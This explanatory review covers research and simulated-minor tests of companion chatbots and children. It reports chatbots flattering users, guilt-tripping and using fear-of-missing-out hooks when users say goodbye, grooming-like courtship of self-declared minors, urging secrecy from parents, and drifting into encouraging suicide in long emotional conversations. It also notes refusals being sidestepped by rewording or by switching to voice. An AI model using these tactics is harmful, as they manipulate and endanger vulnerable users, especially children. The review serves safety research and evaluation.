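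Before release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to an excessive focus on short-term feedback. Both documents give the company's own diagnosis, and they cannot establish how much the ratings contributed because OpenAI changed several things at once. The episode is still good evidence that users can approve of a change that a company later judges to be bad for them.

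Shapira and colleagues have since measured how often reward models give sycophantic replies higher scores. They used factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's own answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies (best-of-N selection) made the chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

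They also suggest that the bias will be stronger when the person who writes a message also rates the reply, because people may prefer answers that match their own beliefs. They have not tested this, but it would apply to any companion app that learns from its users' ratings. On such an app, a 14-year-old who writes that all her friends secretly hate her might rate a reply that agrees more highly than one that gently disagrees.

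Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that prevents tuning from increasing sycophancy. Agreement is hard to detect reliably because a reply can imply it without stating it. A company could penalise appeals to guilt in the same way. These may be easier to detect when they follow a user's explicit goodbye.

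### Features that prolong use

Memory lets a chatbot use information from earlier conversations, which is convenient but also makes it seem more caring. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* lists "memory-like personalization" among the features that can make a computation look like concern. A teenager who has spent months telling one persona about their family may be reluctant to start again elsewhere. OpenAI also found cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though no evidence that it does so broadly. Williams and colleagues warn that memory combined with user feedback could produce a chatbot that behaves harmfully towards only one person, which would be very hard for anyone else to notice.

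After a user leaves a companion app, the app can send notifications in the persona's name that look like messages from a friend. If the company tracks which wording brings people back and keeps the most successful versions, it is selecting for engagement, much as Chai did with replies. None of the experiments described above measured the effect of notifications.

Different ways of making money create different incentives. De Freitas and colleagues examined six companion apps. Three of them (PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai) showed advertisements, and all except Flourish, a wellness app, sold premium add-ons. An app with advertising can earn more from each extra hour of use. An app with a flat subscription earns nothing directly from that hour and has to pay for the computing, but it benefits if an attached user is less likely to cancel. Paid extras give a company a reason to make users want more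 from a character than the free version offers.

Companion chatbots also lack a natural end, such as a friend moving away, and a persona can continue for as long as the company runs it. Knox and colleagues suggest that this makes it harder for users to end a relationship that is no longer good for them. They cite Replika users who felt guilty about deleting or neglecting a companion. As an alternative, they describe versions of the Tamagotchi, a digital pet from the 1990s, in which a well-kept pet could grow up, find a partner and leave. A companion chatbot for teenagers could have a similarly happy ending, although users who had bonded with it might object. Knox and colleagues present these causal links as hypotheses for others to test.

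### Long conversations and weakening safeguards

Safeguards can weaken during a conversation even if nobody tries to get around them. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in 100 conversations on each type of subject, each up to 15 turns long. The tested models stayed close to their default assistant character when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

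The models' position depended mostly on the user's latest message, so the length of a conversation cannot alone explain the drift. Messages that revealed emotional vulnerability were among those that moved the models furthest from the assistant persona. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted as a simulated user described their distress, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. This is worrying for young users because the safeguards may be weakest when a child is most upset.

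The researchers could reduce the harm by keeping the model's internal activity within its normal range, a technique they call activation capping. This requires access to the model's internals, which a company has if it runs the model itself but may not have if it rents one from another firm. Capping could also make a companion chatbot worse at playing characters, because it holds the model close to its assistant persona.

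Lu and colleagues tested models without assigning them a persona, and their conversations were short compared with months of daily chat. A romantic persona starts further from a model's default assistant character, so companion apps may be more prone to the problem, but the experiment did not measure that. Even so, a company that tests its safeguards with single messages will miss failures that appear only after a long emotional exchange.

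### What companies have disclosed

Little is publicly known about how companies train commercial companion chatbots. Chai's paper is unusually detailed, but it dates from 2023. Character.AI has published some technical information about Kaiju, its family of in-house models. *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* (AI Engineer) says these were designed for "engaging conversation" and efficient operation, and *Character.AI's Kaiju* (Ellis, 2025) reports details such as their sizes and methods for running them faster. These details do not show what behaviour the company rewarded. Character.AI later switched to building on open-source models, according to *Character.ai Unveils Efficient Techniques for Large-Scale Pretraining* (Kim, 2025), so information about Kaiju may have little relevance to its more recent chatbots.

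An outsider who reads a child's chat history and sees that the chatbot tried to make the child feel guilty usually cannot tell why it did so. The persona's author may have asked for a clingy character, the company may have rewarded the model for longer conversations during training, or an employee may have written an instruction to keep users online. To find out, investigators would need the system prompt, a description of the training reward, and the model's replies before and after tuning. The cause matters for prevention because deleting one possessive persona will not help if the training reward favours possessive replies from every persona.

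## Experiments on how chatbot language affects people

A guilt appeal in a chat history may not have affected the person who read it. Researchers can test for an effect by randomly assigning people to versions of a chatbot whose wording differs and comparing what they do next. If the groups are large enough, they should be alike in other respects, so the wording is the most likely cause of any difference in behavior.

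### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

An app can respond to a user's departure only if the user announces it, so De Freitas and colleagues first checked how often people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched three sets of conversations for 60 common expressions, such as "ttyl" (talk to you later). Users said goodbye in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, in 11.5% of 20,810 with the wellness app Flourish, and in 11.8% of 2,198 from an earlier study of loneliness. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations and appeared in over half of some of the longest.

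The researchers then collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six popular apps. Each conversation had four exchanges and ended with a goodbye from a prepared list. Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
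| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% |
| Emotional pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Describes holding the user back, or implies that they need permission to go | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

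The shares for the individual tactics add up to more than 100% because some replies used several. The researchers judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's, but none of Flourish's.

De Freitas and his colleagues report an average of 37.4%, or 374 of the 1,000 replies from the first five apps. Including Flourish's 200 replies would lower it to 31%. The average gives each app equal weight, so it does not estimate how often a typical user receives such a reply.

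GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the conversations, although the paper's abstract refers to "real farewells". The apps' replies were genuine, and they show that manipulation can appear within minutes of a first meeting. They don't show what the apps write to someone who has confided in a persona for months, or to a user who says they are 13. For three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so some of the manipulation may come from how people wrote those characters rather than from how the companies trained their models.

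Flourish's result shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them to stay. Flourish focuses on mental health and is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. This fits the idea that commercial incentives matter, though one app is weak evidence.

### What a manipulative goodbye does to adults

The abstract mentions four preregistered experiments with 3,300 US adults, but the paper describes three, with 3,458 participants after exclusions. In a preregistered experiment, researchers record their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

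In the first experiment, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to "Jessie", a companion chatbot that the researchers had built on GPT-4. The app then told them to say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a plain goodbye or a message using one of five tactics from the audit. Participants could then leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes. The last column of the table comes from a later experiment, in which other people rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent such a reply.

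| Jessie's reply | Further messages from the user | Further time | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |

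All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than a plain goodbye did. The paper's most quoted result, an increase of up to 14 times, comes from the fear-of-missing-out reply, after which people sent 3.60 messages, compared with 0.23 after a plain goodbye. The difference is about three messages and less than a minute and a half.

Some of this increase probably reflects ordinary conversational habits. The fear-of-missing-out reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." Most people would ask what it was, whereas a plain goodbye needs no answer. Participants had also said goodbye because the app told them to, and may not have needed to leave. The experiment therefore measures how well a reply reopens a conversation, which is easier than keeping a teenager online when they want to go to bed.

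The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had sent at least one more message. In about three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, including over half of those who replied to "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" Some reassured the chatbot while trying to leave. Others pushed back, with replies such as "Are you threatening me?"

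Afterwards, participants rated how angry, curious, guilty or entertained Jessie's reply had made them feel. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the fear-of-missing-out reply. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words for all five tactics, but not the extra time, which suggests that people protested in short bursts. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase, even though some of the replies seemed designed to provoke guilt. The researchers had expected the result for guilt, because guilt usually depends on an established relationship and participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes. A teenager who has talked to one persona every evening for months might well feel guilty. The evidence about emotions is weaker than the evidence about behaviour because it relies on what people remembered feeling.

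The second experiment tested whether the fear-of-missing-out reply works only after the chatbot has had time to build trust. In it, 1,160 people chatted with the bot for either 5 or 15 minutes, and the reply worked equally well in both groups. People who received it were more curious than those who received a plain goodbye, but no more likely to think they would enjoy continuing. A child could therefore be susceptible to this tactic on the first day, before a parent has noticed any attachment.

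The third experiment tested whether manipulation could hurt the company. Another 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app, then rated whether they would stop using it or criticise it to others, and whether the company should be legally liable or deserved to be sued. The restraint and neglect replies scored worse than a plain goodbye on every measure. Pressure to respond made people more likely to say they would leave and complain, while premature exit raised only their ratings of the company's liability. Fear of missing out did not detectably worsen any of the ratings, even though people recognised it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye.

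A company that cares about its reputation therefore has a reason to stop its characters from grabbing users by the arm in role-play, but no such reason to give up the most effective tactic. The participants were adults imagining themselves as customers, and their stated intentions may not match what they would do. A 13-year-old may also put up with possessiveness from a favourite character that would drive away an adult who had just met that character.

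### Warm language and young adolescents

Kim and colleagues studied 284 parent-child pairs, with children aged 11 to 15. Each person read two short transcripts, in random order, rather than chatting with a chatbot themselves. In both transcripts, a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project.

In one transcript, the chatbot uses a relational style, with lines such as "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." In the other, a "transparent" chatbot is kind but points out that AI has no feelings, and talks about what students in general go through. Both chatbots suggest that the student speak to the group again. The transcripts are 175 and 179 words long.

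Among participants who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 66.8% of adolescents preferred the relational chatbot, 13.8% preferred the transparent one and 19.4% liked both equally. Parents were more cautious than their children, but 53.4% still preferred the relational chatbot, while 28.8% preferred the transparent one and 17.8% liked both equally. These percentages leave out 31 adolescents, of whom 27 did not want to talk to either chatbot and four were unsure. When they are included, about 60% of adolescents preferred the relational chatbot.

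| Adolescents' rating (1–5) | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likability | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

Kim and her colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two chatbots similarly helpful, because the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). This is hard to accept because the averages differed more on helpfulness than on trust, where the difference was significant (p = 0.015). The statistical models adjusted for characteristics such as age, gender and parents' education, which may explain the discrepancy. Judging by the published averages, spread and sample size, a simple comparison without these adjustments would have found a significant difference in helpfulness too.

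The researchers suggest that chatbots for young people could regularly remind users that AI has no feelings without becoming less helpful, but their data suggest that adolescents may find such a chatbot slightly less helpful. The reminders may still be worthwhile, since the largest difference was in emotional closeness, which could plausibly lead to dependence.

The adolescents who preferred the relational style were worse off in some respects. Kim and her colleagues used scales on which the average young person scores 50 and most score between 40 and 60. Parents' ratings of family relationships averaged 46.6 for adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot, 51.9 for those who preferred the transparent one and 50.7 for those who liked both. The relational group also reported more stress than the transparent group (55.8 against 51.6) and more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9). Their friendships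 were poorer than those of adolescents who liked both chatbots, but not clearly poorer than the transparent group's. Depressive symptoms did not differ significantly between the groups, and the results for social isolation were inconclusive.

Kim and her colleagues describe the adolescents drawn to the relational style as socially and emotionally vulnerable. That is fair in comparison with the transparent group, but it could mislead, because the relational group's average anxiety was close to normal. The transparent group was unusually calm, and it was small, at about 35 adolescents. A preference for the relational style is far too common to serve as a warning sign in any one child.

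The transcripts also differ in more than the chatbot's style. The student in the relational version says "Today was awful", while the one in the transparent version says "Today wasn't good", so readers may have been reacting partly to a more emotional student. More importantly, someone reading another person's conversation has confided nothing and has no reason to return, so the ratings reflect a first impression. Kim and her colleagues cite a study in which people who used a relational chatbot for a week felt a stronger bond with it than people who used a less personal one, so the impression can probably last into real use. Whether it leads to dependence in 11- to 15-year-olds is unknown.

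### Weeks of chatbot use

A longer trial can show whether chatbot use affects people's lives beyond their next few messages. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. They assigned each person a chatbot format (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

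None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of these outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. People who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, tended to be more dependent on it.

The researchers did not randomly assign how much each person used the chatbot, so the result for heavy users does not prove that heavy use does harm. People who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have turned to the chatbot more. The trial also cannot show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper from the same collaboration between OpenAI and MIT, lists the trial's research questions, all of which compare one kind of chatbot use with another.

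In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking with the chatbot Replika or playing word games. Overall, Replika had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships.

Some people did report effects. Those who most wanted company at the start tended to see Replika as more human, and those who saw it as more human said it had affected their social lives more. Anthropomorphism theory would predict this pattern. But the researchers' measure of impact ignored direction, so saying Replika had greatly helped one's friendships produced the same score as saying it had greatly harmed them. People who want company and see the chatbot as human may therefore be more open to its influence, whether helpful or harmful.

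*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) also reports that, four weeks after the study ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. This is evidence that not everyone who tries a companion chatbot gets hooked. However, the researchers chose Replika for the participants and paid them to use it. A teenager who finds a companion app alone and picks the character may be much more interested.

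Short-term benefits are also possible. In the earlier loneliness study that De Freitas and his colleagues used for their count of goodbyes, 314 people talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. De Freitas and his colleagues report that such conversations can ease loneliness. This does not contradict the longer trials, because a conversation could make someone feel better that evening without changing how lonely they are a month later.

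All these trials report averages, which can hide serious harm to a few people. If a companion chatbot badly harmed one user in 50, it would harm about two of the roughly 90 people in Guingrich and Graziano's chatbot group. The researchers might easily miss that harm or attribute it to chance.

### Changing people's opinions

Persuasion experiments measure whether a chatbot can change what people think, not whether it can make them attached to it. They are still relevant because they show how much a chatbot's influence depends on the setting.

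The largest test of a chatbot in everyday use found very little influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and paid US voters to use it. After four weeks of normal conversation, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group kept the normal chatbot. The second group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The third group kept the normal chatbot but had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

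Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how much opinions normally vary. One open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Expressed as votes on a hypothetical ballot, the shift was 1 percentage point for the covert persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

Many users in the covert group never received an argument, because 40% of the group never discussed the economy, even after the researchers added prompts to encourage it. Low exposure only partly explains the small effect, since the estimated effect on those who did receive an argument was only 0.068. A passing mention, typically 54 words, may be too weak to change a mind. The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and was a little less willing to keep using it.

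This is reassuring about hidden political influence, but much less so about companion chatbots. A chatbot may go weeks without an opening to discuss basic income, while a romantic persona can bring up the relationship in every message. It can also do so openly, because the user came for affection, which makes it more like the open conversation than the covert one. However, Velez and his colleagues measured opinions on a policy that few people feel strongly about, so neither figure can be applied to attachment or self-harm.

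Open persuasion can also change what people do with their own money. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children. In their other experiments, it out-persuaded champion debaters. The advantage seemed to come from producing a lot of information quickly, because coached experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. Companion chatbots mostly offer attention and affection rather than information, so the result does not establish that they would be equally persuasive.

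People may also think well of a chatbot that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. The chatbot could strengthen belief as well as weaken it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the chatbot as more informative and collaborative than those who heard the case against, and trusted AI more afterwards. A teenager's good opinion of a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that it is treating them well.

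In the same experiments, later corrections reversed the increase in belief in conspiracies, and instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting them. But a fact-check can correct a false claim more easily than it can undo an attachment, and a companion chatbot can pressure a child without stating anything false.

### What results from adults can tell us about children

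None of these researchers exposed a child to grooming-like chat, and an ethics board would be very unlikely to allow it. The chatbot would have to win the child's trust, encourage secrecy and perhaps introduce sexual talk, so the experiment would inflict the harm it was meant to measure. The child would gain nothing from taking part. Parents could not reasonably agree to it, and a child who was told in advance would not react naturally. Kim and her colleagues had consent from parents and assent from their children, and still used transcripts about a school project.

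Researchers therefore have to extrapolate from adults, and some inferences are safer than others. A curiosity hook would probably also work on teenagers, because it worked on adults after five minutes, it required no bond, and nothing suggests that teenagers lack curiosity. The politeness that kept some adults talking may be common among teenagers too, although some would just close the app.

The size of the effect on adolescents is much harder to guess. Their sensitivity to acceptance and rejection is a reason to expect them to respond more strongly than adults, particularly to a persona they regard as a friend. But many have grown up with apps that repeatedly prompt them to come back, and may have learned to ignore such prompts. De Freitas and his colleagues list adolescents as a subject for future research. The experiments with adults don't show how long a manipulative goodbye would keep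 a 14-year-old online.

The experiments also do not support conclusions about sexual grooming. Jessie's users spent 15 minutes with a chatbot and then received a single manipulative message, whereas grooming-like chat combines many messages over days or months. The experiments show that particular elements of grooming-like language can affect behaviour, but not what happens when a chatbot uses them all on a lonely child. The trials that lasted weeks did not try to manipulate participants' attachment.

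A safer kind of experiment would remove manipulation. A company whose chatbot already sends guilt-inducing replies when users say goodbye could switch them off for a random half of its teenage users, then compare how late the two groups stay online and how they feel after a month. No child would receive more manipulation than before, although the company would have to justify continuing it for the other half. If the replies proved harmful, the company could switch them off for everyone. Companies already have the means to do this. Chai ran live comparisons of the same kind on its own users to find out what kept them talking.

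## Tests by adults posing as children

Researchers are not allowed to expose children to grooming-like chat, but an adult can pose as a child instead. In a simulated-minor test, researchers invent a child, open an account in that child's name and tell a publicly available chatbot the child's age. They follow a conversation plan, save the chatbot's replies and sort them by type of harm.

Testers can improvise or send a fixed list of messages. Improvising lets them react as a child might, but it also means they influence where the conversation goes. A fixed list allows fair comparisons between products, or of one product on different dates, although few children talk that way.

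### Fifty hours on Character.AI

ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, published in September 2025, describes a fairly loose test of Character.AI. ParentsTogether Action ran it with the Heat Initiative, and both groups campaign for children's safety online. The researchers invented five children, partly from documented conversations between real children and the app:

| Persona | Age | Situation |
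|---|---|---|
| Olivia | 12 | Curious about crushes, wants to fit in |
| Emma | 13 | Autistic and depressed, often lonely |
| Amir | 14 | New in the area, has few friends, wants a girlfriend |
| River | 14 | Recently came out as nonbinary, knows no other queer people in town |
| Connor | 15 | Father has lost his job, growing interest in politics |

Character.AI did not accept users under 13, so Olivia's account gave her age as 13, but she told each character she was 12. The other accounts gave the persona's age. In every conversation, the tester also stated the persona's age within five minutes.

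For each persona, the researchers picked ten characters that would appeal to such a child and that already had at least 5,000 interactions. They talked to each of the 50 characters for 15 minutes. They then dropped those that gave perfunctory answers and talked for 30 to 60 minutes with the 26 that asked questions and offered ideas. With one long conversation for each of the 26, the total would be 25 to 39 hours, including the short conversations. The researchers report about 50 hours, so they presumably talked to some characters several times.

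They counted each reply with harmful content as one harmful interaction, whatever its length. They found 669, or about one every four and a half minutes.

| Category | Harmful replies | Share | Examples from the coding list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | 44% | Simulated sexual activity, flirting, excessive praise, hiding the relationship from parents |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | 26% | Claiming to be human, asking for more time together, expressing hurt at being apart |
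| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | 15% | Threats, dangerous suggestions, promoting drink or drugs |
| Mental health risks | 58 | 9% | Unqualified advice, comments that damage self-esteem |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | 7% | Hateful language, failing to challenge stereotypes |

All the grooming conversations involved characters with adult personas. Some characters praised the child lavishly and said they had a special relationship that nobody else would understand. Several told the child to hide the relationship from their parents. These replies resemble both the trust-building and the later demand for silence described in the Sexual Grooming Model, sometimes within one conversation.

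Other characters insisted they were real people, made up evidence for it and cast doubt on adults who disagreed. Some claimed to have felt abandoned while the child was away. When the testers took breaks, many characters sent messages asking them to return, including a homework helper whose message was unrelated to homework. The adult testers all felt some compulsion to keep talking longer than they had intended, although they knew they were talking to chatbots.

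Character.AI told the news site Mashable that it was reviewing the findings but could not comment on the test's design because nobody had consulted it before publication. A spokesperson also objected to the word "grooming" because the exchanges were not between two people.

### How to read the figure of 669

The grooming category covers simulated sexual activity, but also cuddling, stroking a face and picking someone up. Many parents would object if an adult character did any of these to a 12-year-old, even in a story. But without a breakdown, readers can't tell how many of the 296 replies were sexual. The line between the two largest categories is also partly arbitrary, because the coding list counts encouragement to keep secrets as emotional manipulation and encouragement to hide the relationship as grooming.

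The total also mixes replies that the tester invited with replies that came unprompted. In some conversations the researchers raised a sensitive topic to see what would happen, and in others the character raised it. Amir asked the homework helper to pretend to be a school friend so that his parents wouldn't get suspicious, and it agreed. Emma only mentioned that she took medication for depression, and a Star Wars character said she was too young for it, suggested that she stop and coached her on hiding this from her parents. The reply to Emma is more worrying, because a child could get one like it just by talking about their life.

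The choice of characters also raised the count. Dropping the 24 least talkative ones left more time for those most likely to develop a relationship, and the list included a "boyfriend" and an "Enticed Stepsister". This is only a limited problem because children also choose their characters and abandon dull ones, and a random sample of the site's 18 million or so characters would probably be mostly ones that hardly anybody uses. The selection is suitable for studying what a lonely 14-year-old might find, but not what the average teenager on the site encounters.

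Both organisations wanted Character.AI restricted to adults, and in describing their method they do not mention a second coder who was unaware of the test's aim. Independent coding matters because people disagree about such judgments. In *CAREBench*, a child-safety benchmark, a second parent re-rated replies to 30 prompts as acceptable or unacceptable and agreed with the first parent 78% of the time. However, ParentsTogether Action published its full transcripts, so sceptics can check its count.

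The rate of one harmful reply every four and a half minutes can't be applied to all the hours teenagers spend on the app, because the researchers designed personas with problems and looked for harmful replies. Even without a representative sample, the tests show that adult characters courted users who said they were 12 to 15 and whose accounts were registered to minors. This happened with the limits in place that Character.AI had announced in December 2024 on what teenagers could write and receive. The filters caught some things. One blocked Emma's attempt to disclose self-harm and showed a helpline instead, but when she reworded it, the character replied approvingly.

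### The Common Sense Media and Stanford assessments

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, had published its own tests five months earlier. It worked with Brainstorm, a mental health laboratory at Stanford University's medical school. Its investigators posed as teenagers on Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. They used an existing list of ways chatbots had mistreated users, such as sexual misconduct, manipulation and encouragement of self-harm, and tried to get the chatbots to do the same to them. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) concludes that nobody under 18 should use such apps.

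Of the three products, only Character.AI admitted teenagers, so only the Character.AI test examined protections meant for them. Nomi and Replika were for adults, and both companies said so in reply. The tests of those two show what a teenager could find after entering a false birthdate, which the researchers considered easy. Nomi's chief executive, Alex Cardinell, supported stronger age checks provided users stayed anonymous, according to Egypt Independent.

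Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) reports that Character.AI refused many messages from teen accounts, but testers still got harmful replies. Some found that the restrictions seemed to disappear when they spoke instead of typing. In one spoken conversation, a character engaged in sexual talk with an account modelled on a 14-year-old, even though the tester had been explicit about the age. A company that checked only its text chat would have missed this. The assessment also records some good behaviour, such as sensible guidance on friendship and peer pressure.

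Nina Vasan, who runs Brainstorm, told Stanford University that abusive and manipulative behaviour appeared so quickly that it was probably not rare. This doesn't follow, because the testers were trying to provoke such replies, and in one published example the tester proposed the suggestive role-play. The tests do show that such replies take little effort to provoke, which matters when the user is a curious or reckless teenager.

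In another of their examples, an investigator posing as a teenage girl told an AI companion that she was hearing voices, then that she was thinking of going out into the woods. The chatbot responded as if this were an adventure for the two of them. This example is harder to dismiss because she had not asked for anything forbidden or tried to trick the chatbot, and a real girl in that state might write much the same.

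### Journalists and Meta's chatbots

The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 on hundreds of conversations its journalists held with Meta's assistant and with characters on Meta's platforms. Some of the chatbots took part in sexual role-play with users who identified themselves as minors. Meta called the testing manufactured. It said that over 30 days, sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' replies to users under 18, and that it had nevertheless taken further measures.

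Meta's figure works out at one sexual reply in 5,000. Tests with simulated minors do not provide a rate like this, though Meta's depends on what the company counted as sexual. The average includes replies to requests for homework help and recipes, and the sexual replies probably went to a small number of teenagers who each received many. The Journal's result and Meta's can therefore both be correct. A teenager who steers a character towards romance may get a sexual reply within minutes, while most teenagers never see one.

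Ticong (2026), in *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*, reports that contractors for Meta used fake teen accounts to test competitors, including Character.AI. Common Sense Media rates Meta's own chatbot, Meta AI, an "Unacceptable Risk" on the website of its Youth AI Safety Institute.

eWeek's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals* describes an investigation in which researchers posing as troubled teenagers gradually steered conversations from grievances to plans for violence. Several chatbots became more dangerous as the conversations went on, and only Anthropic's Claude consistently refused to help.

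### The 1,200 ChatGPT responses

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, instead of a companion app. The test had two parts, one with child accounts and one without. CCDH's *Fake Friend* (2025) reported that more than half of ChatGPT's replies in the part without child accounts were harmful, but this figure is often cited as describing replies to 13-year-olds.

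In the first part, researchers opened accounts for three invented 13-year-olds and recorded structured conversations of up to two hours about self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. PBS reported that Associated Press journalists reviewed more than three hours of this material and found that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky behaviour but supplied detailed, personalised plans anyway. When ChatGPT refused, the researchers could get an answer with a simple pretext.

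For the second part, the researchers sent their prompts repeatedly through the API, the connection that software developers use to reach OpenAI's models directly. They judged 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) harmful, according to a summary in Commbox's *Fake friend*. These responses may differ from what ChatGPT would show to someone whose account says they are 13. Press coverage blurred this distinction. For example, Vilcarino (2025) writes as though the 1,200 responses came from the conversations with the fake teenagers.

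Vilcarino also gives 20 set prompts for each of the three personas. If the researchers used all 60, they sent each about 20 times. Repeating prompts is sensible because replies vary, but the result is then based on 60 messages, all chosen to be risky, rather than 1,200 different situations.

Altiorem's *Fake friend* reports that 47% of ChatGPT's harmful responses ended with personalised suggestions for continuing the conversation. This result has had less attention, but it is the most relevant to emotional manipulation. Such an offer is helpful in an ordinary exchange, but after advice on extreme dieting it encourages a vulnerable child to go further. Prompts about eating disorders produced the highest rate of harmful responses, at 66%. OpenAI replied that it was still working on how ChatGPT handles such conversations.

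### Benchmarks from 2026

Academic benchmarks use published prompts and a scoring procedure that others can repeat, rather than relying on a tester's improvisation and a campaigner's judgment. *CAREBench* contains 500 prompts in 12 categories, four of which represent a child using the chatbot. Language models wrote the prompts, and a clinical psychologist and a child-protection practitioner checked the relevant ones for realism. Three other language models score each response, with weights chosen to match the verdicts of parents and clinicians.

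The seven models tested failed on 2.3% (Claude Fable 5) to 58% (GPT-5.4) of the prompts. Even the best models had difficulty with prompts about emotional dependency, with Claude Fable 5 failing on 17% of them and GPT-5.5 on 44%. One prompt came from a child whose parents had taken away their phone after discovering a Replika companion. Kimi K2 Thinking promised never to leave and said the parents could not remove it from every other device the child might use.

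A low failure rate on *CAREBench* can overstate how safe a model is for children. *CAREBench* also scored an imaginary model that answers every prompt with the same one-line refusal, and its judges found 99.9% of those answers acceptable. A refusal is the right reply to an adult who wants help deceiving a child, but it could feel like another rejection to a child who has just confided that nobody else understands them. The prompts are also single messages, so the benchmark cannot detect courtship that builds up over weeks, and no model was playing a user-written companion persona.

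Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested whether information about a child's age improves chatbots' answers. They wrote questions typical of 7- to 11-year-olds and presented them with no sign of the user's age, with hints that the user was a child, and with an explicit age. Hints raised quality scores by 9–47%, depending on the model, and an explicit age added a further 10–30%. In longer conversations with a simulated child, quality fell by almost one point at most on a five-point scale.

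This can be consistent with the Character.AI test, in which stating an age had so little effect. Little prevents a general-purpose model from simplifying its answers and taking care when a user writes "I am nine", whereas the models on Character.AI also had to maintain a persona.

Commercial filters add little protection against emotional manipulation. According to *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Google's filters for Gemini cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. A reply telling a 13-year-old that nobody else understands her would fit none of these categories.

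### Testing the same product twice

In the strictest simulated-minor test so far, Common Sense Media sent the same prompts to ChatGPT on teen accounts before and after OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. The first round ran in July and early August. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts across both rounds.

ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play before and after the launch, in marked contrast to the companion apps of 2025. But it missed some less obvious cues and answered a few messages as though it were the teenager's partner.

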